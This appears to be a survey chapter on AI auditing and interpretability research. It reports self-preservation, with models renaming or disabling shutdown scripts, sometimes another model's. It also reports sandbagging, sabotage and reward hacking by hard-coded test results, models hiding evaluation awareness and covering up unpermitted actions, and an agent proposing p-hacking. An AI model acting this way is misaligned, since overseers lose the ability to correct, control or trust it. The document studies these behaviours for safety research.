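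A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes meant to detect deception. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three innocent models. If the test had included only the sandbaggers, the same performance would have looked better, at one out of two. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

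The most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test. This always restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried sparse autoencoders and found that features for errors, hedging and refusal were more active in those models. Their post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* acknowledges that this analysis left "maybe too much room for personal interpretation". Taylor and colleagues also warn that a method's success once the answers are known is not strong evidence that it would have won the game.

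Auditing worked better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade audits. They added two benign models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per round of auditing, and one human auditor used its reports and transcripts to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32.

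The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the averages hid them because even the innocent models sometimes misbehaved. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This illustrates Olah and Jermyn's complaint that summary statistics throw away most of the data.

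### AI agents as investigators

Human investigators can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like, which lets them estimate its success rate. Anthropic's agent, which had tools for conversation, data search and interpretability, solved the Marks game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

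If runs are independent, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. So a larger group that succeeds 42% of the time is either repeating the same mistakes or failing to recognise the right answer when one member finds it. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may overstate their ability.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how an agent can settle on a hypothesis. After using interpretability tools, the agent suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often. It asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and when the model told it to pack bottled water, the agent wrote "BINGO!" The agent could have tested its hypothesis better by also asking an ordinary model the same question.

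Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model to deny it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

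| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's part | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

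The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, which counts against the argument that they are best at discovering unknowns, since that is the task in these investigations. They did help with a model that was hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, but three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15. The weak results may be partly due to the agent, and a more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence. For example, when one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming formats, but the agent followed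 up with generic questions about puzzles and code.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The success rate averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model that develops a problem on its own. They also cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, which could make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

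*AuditBench* says almost nothing about false alarms. The agent submits ten guesses and wins if any of them is right, and there are no innocent models. If every winning run with the best tool had exactly one correct guess, about 94% of all its guesses would be wrong. (Some of these might describe real quirks that Llama had already.)

Games with planted answers avoid a problem with scoring agents against published explanations, which is that the explanations can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* scored agents this way on six circuits and traced some of the disagreements to human error. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. An agent that questioned this label would have lost points, even though the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time on 150 ordinary passages.

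### When hypotheses cost almost nothing

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured false alarms in systems where one model proposes patterns in another's behaviour, for example that its summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than a fifth of the time. On average, between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing methods were false, depending on the method.

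Making hypotheses quicker to generate and test can make this worse, because people usually test their best ideas first and the additional ones are less likely to be true. Suppose a researcher has time to test 20 hypotheses, of which five are true, and the tests detect 80% of real patterns and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. About 16% of the patterns the researcher reports will be false. In the same time, an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses, of which only 20 are true. It finds 16 real patterns instead of 4, but it also reports 99 false ones, so about 86% of the patterns it reports are false.

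Analysts' time used to limit this kind of search. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale (2026)*, about agents that help people run product experiments, points out that it no longer does. In a number of sessions, the agent even suggested ways to get a positive result, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. A reader of the final report may have no way of knowing what was tried, because typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard, according to *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do science.

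Agents can also get a single statistical test wrong. *Fisher-R1 (2026)* describes how GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a cancer dataset, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported an effect. A rank-based test, which outliers hardly influence, showed no effect.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM (2026)* studies p-hacking using a case with a known answer, as auditing games do. Its researchers had language models classify peer reviews as human-written or AI-generated, using reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. Any analysis that finds many AI-generated reviews must therefore be wrong. The paper proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet, so that researchers can't choose the prompt based on that model's answers.

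Madras and colleagues instead let the agent explore freely and test its findings afterwards. The agent spends half its queries looking for patterns, and the other half goes on testing each candidate with new queries. The test converts each p-value into an e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the expected amount at the end is at most $1, however long the betting goes on, so researchers can keep adding data to a promising case without inflating the false-alarm rate. One possible conversion is

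e = 0.5/√p,

which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, researchers report the k patterns with the largest e-values, choosing the largest k for which the smallest of those values is at least K/(kα). For five patterns out of 20 to pass at a target of 10%, each needs an e-value of at least 40, or a p-value of about 0.00016. The most common correction for the false discovery rate would accept five patterns at 0.025. The stricter rule has the advantage that its guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related, and an agent's hypotheses often overlap.

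A less strict version of this rule lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target for every method, but it lost 36% of the true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of these with a new procedure that doesn't require fixing the number of hypotheses beforehand. The guarantee covers only the pattern as tested, so an auditor can still misread what a real pattern means.

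*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers should use agents mainly to attack hypotheses, since agents can easily produce plausible but conflicting ones from a single data set. Agents make it easy to propose thousands of patterns, but they also make it easy to test them. An auditing benchmark could encourage such testing by including models with no planted behavior and deducting points for every wrong guess.

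## Planned rhymes and shutdown resistance: how two laboratories explore

Outside an auditing game, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so researchers who notice something odd in a model must decide where to look, how long to keep looking, and what would show that they were right. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have answered these questions differently, as two investigations from 2025 show. Anthropic's team used an elaborate new tool to find out how Claude writes rhymes. DeepMind's team wanted to know why Gemini avoided being shut down, so they read its written reasoning and then changed the prompt.

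### How Claude ends a couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". It could have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

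The team expected the model to improvise its rhymes, because language models learn to predict one token at a time. They expected to find two separate pathways, one for meaning and one for sound, that met at the last word.

To look for these pathways, they trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features, few of them active at once, but it is trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. They ran it in place of the MLPs on a single prompt, kept the attention patterns at their original values, and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. Under these conditions, each feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions as arrows running from the prompt to the output.

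Contrary to the team's expectations, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Arrows led from features for the sound of "grab it" to the "rabbit" and "habit" features, and from there to words in the new line.

An attribution graph describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. In both cases, the earlier words in the line also changed so that the new ending made sense. This is the best evidence for planning, because if the model were improvising, the interventions would not be expected to change those earlier words.

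The result is also more believable because the team expected otherwise, which makes confirmation bias an unlikely explanation. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. They also reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they could have been satisfied with a wrong explanation in some of those cases.

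### Looking for plans in other models

According to a project description on Manifund, a website for funding research, Anthropic had given only one piece of evidence, from a single prompt. This criticism is a little harsh, because the team looked at other poems, but the published account did rest mainly on one couplet. The project aimed to collect quantitative evidence with steering vectors, which could make a model rhyme with "rain" instead of "quick".

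In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues proposed much simpler tests than Anthropic's and applied them to many models. They found that steering a model at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with about a billion weights. They got similar results when a model was about to answer a question.

Patching experiments on open models gave more mixed results. In most of the models tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but patching those activations hardly affected the rhyme. These models kept using the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line. Only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came to rely on the line break, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect in that model.

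These findings are compatible. Steering shows that a model will follow a plan researchers insert at the line break, whereas patching tests whether the model normally stores one there. A steering vector might work through a pathway the model rarely uses, as some of Makelov's patches did in GPT-2. The evidence that Claude planned its couplet is good, but it doesn't show that language models generally plan rhymes the same way.

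The later studies also make it unclear whether the transcoder was necessary. Planning was one of two obvious possibilities before anyone drew a graph, and a researcher could have tested for it with a probe and a steering vector. The graph did identify the model's specific candidate words, which a probe trained on rhyme sounds would not have done.

### Why Gemini avoided a shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

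The researchers told Gemini to solve a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. Gemini got each problem by running a command called next_task. The third time it ran the command, it received a problem and a notice that running the command again would shut the machine down. Gemini could not obey the notice and also submit its answers, but it could inspect or alter the shutdown script.

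The team first read the reasoning that Gemini writes out before acting. In the episodes where it had been warned about the shutdown and still didn't comply, Gemini wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. From this, the team hypothesized that the instructions had not made clear to Gemini which one took priority. They tested this by changing the instructions and running 1,000 episodes of each version.

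| What the researchers told Gemini | Ran the command immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates Gemini's resistance, because the team counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, including submitting answers early or saving them. With the warning, though, some of the remaining 16% of episodes were more worrying, because Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

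Seeing no failures in 1,000 episodes doesn't rule them out. If the true rate were 0.3%, the team would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none. They also say that resistance might reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

They had written the successful prompt after studying Gemini's failures, so it might have worked only for Gemini. To check, they gave the same instructions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. This was a small-scale example of exploring on one set of data and confirming on another.

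### What the new prompt could not settle

Changing the prompt was a good test of whether clear priorities would stop the resistance, but a weaker test of why Gemini had resisted. The new prompt also told Gemini to keep running the command, because the team had noticed that it sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. That added instruction may explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

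"Ambiguity" also overstates how unclear the earlier instructions were. The 84% version already required Gemini to comply, but it didn't explicitly give that instruction priority over the maths.

Another possibility is that Gemini treated the situation as a puzzle. The team used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning, and it found uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one. An explicit priority would resolve that uncertainty too.

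Alternatively, Gemini may have a mild preference for continuing to run, which clear instructions override. In the last version in the table, it shut down without resistance once it had finished its work. This counts against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, and Google DeepMind doesn't say that it does. The team's main conclusion is that ambiguous instructions directly caused the resistance. They add that this environment has too many confounders to provide strong evidence of self-preservation.

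A critic replying to the post thought this missed the point, arguing that Gemini recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task but gave more weight to explicit instructions when it had them. AI safety researchers have long worried about this kind of reasoning, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal and developers can't write a prompt forbidding every harmful means to an end. A member of the team answered that working out how to finish one assigned task is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiments gave no evidence of such a tendency. The two agree about nearly everything Gemini did, but disagree about whether this reasoning is already dangerous when it is confined to one task.

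### Palisade's results on other models

Palisade had been making its own instructions clearer at the same time. The strictest prompt in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* told models that they "MUST" allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. The wording therefore explains at least part of the difference between the two groups' results. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, which is an easier standard for models to meet, so the definition of resistance doesn't explain the difference.

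The clearest exception is xAI's Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that its rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter prompt. If Grok had only been unsure which instruction took priority, the rate should have fallen. Palisade's researchers thought that ambiguity and survival behaviour might each play a part but could not fully explain the resistance.

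Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Resistance to shutdown differed greatly between models, and small changes to the prompt affected it. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules, than when it was in the user's message.

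DeepMind's explanation has therefore held up for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this environment, but not for every model. The DeepMind team later noted that Palisade had found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with DeepMind's wording. The team suggested that a model specialised for coding might treat the shutdown script as a coding puzzle. This is plausible, but the team had no access to those models' internals and did not test it.

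Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a later experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had worked well. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing assigned goals. Protecting another model is different from protecting oneself, but a conflict between solving maths problems and obeying a shutdown notice can't explain why Gemini disabled the mechanism.

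### DeepMind's rules for exploring

In December 2025 the DeepMind team published advice based on its experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which also explained why the team now gives sparse autoencoders lower priority. The paper says that researchers can easily fool themselves and proposes ways to prevent this. For projects driven by curiosity rather than a specific problem, the team recommends four constraints.

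The first is to start in a setting likely to be useful for several reasons, such as a deployed model that deceives people or a model that reasons at length before answering. The team excludes toy networks and small models such as GPT-2 from these settings because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems, so projects on them need a stronger justification. The work on modular addition and the indirect-object circuit would have needed one under this standard.

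The second is to fix the length of exploration beforehand. The team aims for two weeks, though slow experiments may need longer. During that time researchers can follow their curiosity, stopping every few days to ask what they have learned. When the time runs out, they should review the project, ideally with someone outside it. If they have no results to show, they may set one more fixed period, but not a third.

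The next step is to choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal that shows whether the research is making progress. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but the team wants the result to be about behaviour. Showing that steering with a vector increases blackmail is better than showing that a feature seems to represent some concept and has an effect.

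Finally, the team advises researchers to develop more complicated methods only when simple ones fail. The simple ones include prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering. The team's main example is the shutdown investigation, which did not require examining Gemini's activations.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows how the rules can work together. They compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When given the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at going back over its work. Training may therefore have mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial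 part of the reasoning model's performance.

Venhoff and Arcuschin chose this task after forming their hypothesis, which the rules allow. The task was still a real test, because the combined model could have failed. But researchers who choose a task after forming their hypothesis can try several and report only the one that worked. The rule would protect better against wishful thinking if researchers wrote down the task and the result they needed before running it, and reported every task they tried.

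The time limit addresses wasted effort more directly. Its downside is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have found. The team's evidence is its own experience, with no comparison of projects with and without a limit.

### Lindsey's looser approach

Jack Lindsey, the first author of the rhyme study, works differently. According to the DeepMind team, his group of about five people at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and anything else until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

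The main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, to make Sonnet less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, this simple vector worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for grounding research in objective tasks.

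The project is a poor example of why researchers should start with a proxy task, though. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then blackmailed people more often. Starting with a proxy task would have been risky here, because a group trying to maximise blackmail could easily have found a vector that caused it without affecting evaluation awareness.

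The looser approach partly shares that problem. Many vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail anyone. The group had to investigate further to find out which ones actually changed its beliefs. If they preferred a vector partly because it produced misbehaviour, the misbehaviour is weaker evidence that Sonnet had been hiding something, for the same reason that a neuron chosen for its high correlation can't confirm that correlation. The vector might also contain something related to misalignment itself. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. The usual control is to steer equally hard along unrelated directions and see whether this causes as much misbehaviour.

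Another project under Lindsey, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to how strongly the model was playing the Assistant. They found a task only after this, which was to test whether holding the model at a high value along this direction made it harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension might have forced them to stop before they found that task.

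The DeepMind team accepts that Lindsey's group has been unusually successful, and attributes this to the group's good judgement and early access to new models. Someone who is among the first to look inside a frontier model is likely to find something, so a time limit matters less. The team doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages. That seems right about access, but good judgement is harder to use as a criterion because researchers mostly learn who has it after seeing the results.

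### The case for curiosity

Other critics think the DeepMind team's whole way of choosing projects is a mistake. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how the greatest ones will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

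David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, made a similar argument in his talk *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares pragmatic interpretability to glassmaking in Murano, near Venice, where craftsmen around 1600 made lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used the local glass to improve the telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable opportunity to study what thinking is, since it is the first example of rational thought outside humans that people can take apart.

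A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped the telescope would provide relevant evidence. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports curiosity directed by a major question, which is closer to Faraday's search for induction in 1831 than to undirected exploration. It is still evidence against requiring research to have a practical use.

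Newton, Darwin and Galileo all succeeded, like most of Steinle's explorers, so we can't judge from their stories how often curiosity leads to success. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, more practical steps.

The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that a strict time limit may prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be. They want part of the field to do curiosity-driven basic science, but they expect that too many people already choose it because it is the most appealing kind of work, so they think one more researcher would do more good by moving towards practical problems. They also say people can treat the two-week limit as a check-in, and continue if they consciously decide that the project still looks promising.

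This argument could be right even if Ngo is right about breakthroughs. It depends on how researchers currently divide their time, but the team offers only an impression of that and says it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

Results so far are also a poor guide to the value of rare breakthroughs. Suppose a curiosity-driven project has a 1 in 200 chance of producing something worth 1,000 units, and a practical project has an even chance of producing something worth 4. The curiosity-driven project is worth 5 units on average and the practical one only 2. But 20 curiosity-driven projects would have less than a 10% chance of even one success, so after several years they would probably look like a waste. They would look much the same if the chance were 1 in 2,000 and each were worth only half a unit on average, so case histories can't distinguish the two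 situations.

How the laboratories explore also depends on how soon their results have to be useful. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five. On that view, even a great discovery is worth little if it has no application for thirty years. Bau's questions about the nature of thought have no such deadline.

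### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to explain completely how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than DeepMind's ten years.

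One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did this, and what in its situation or training led to it. Such investigations start from a specific event, as DeepMind's did with Gemini, so researchers have less need to search for a question.

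The other main reason is that newer models' written reasoning may reveal less, which matters for DeepMind's advice to read that reasoning first. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The shutdown investigation worked because Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning expressed concern about the unfinished maths. If a newer model resisted shutdown without writing anything relevant, researchers could still vary the prompt, but they would have less to guide their changes. Simple methods may therefore fail more often than they did in 2025.

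Anthropic's team is responding with monitors that inspect activations directly, some based on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It trains two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

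Training rewards these descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true or readable. Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness. This time, besides measuring reconstruction, the researchers checked their findings with other methods and gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Lindsey says the tools are still not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

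The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, including work that describes their cognition at levels other than individual features and circuits. Generalisation here means how training on one kind of example changes a model's behaviour in other situations, and Anthropic wants to predict these changes before training makes a model misaligned. Because this question has an obvious use, it would meet DeepMind's standard for a useful setting, but Bau's broader question of what it means to think probably would not.
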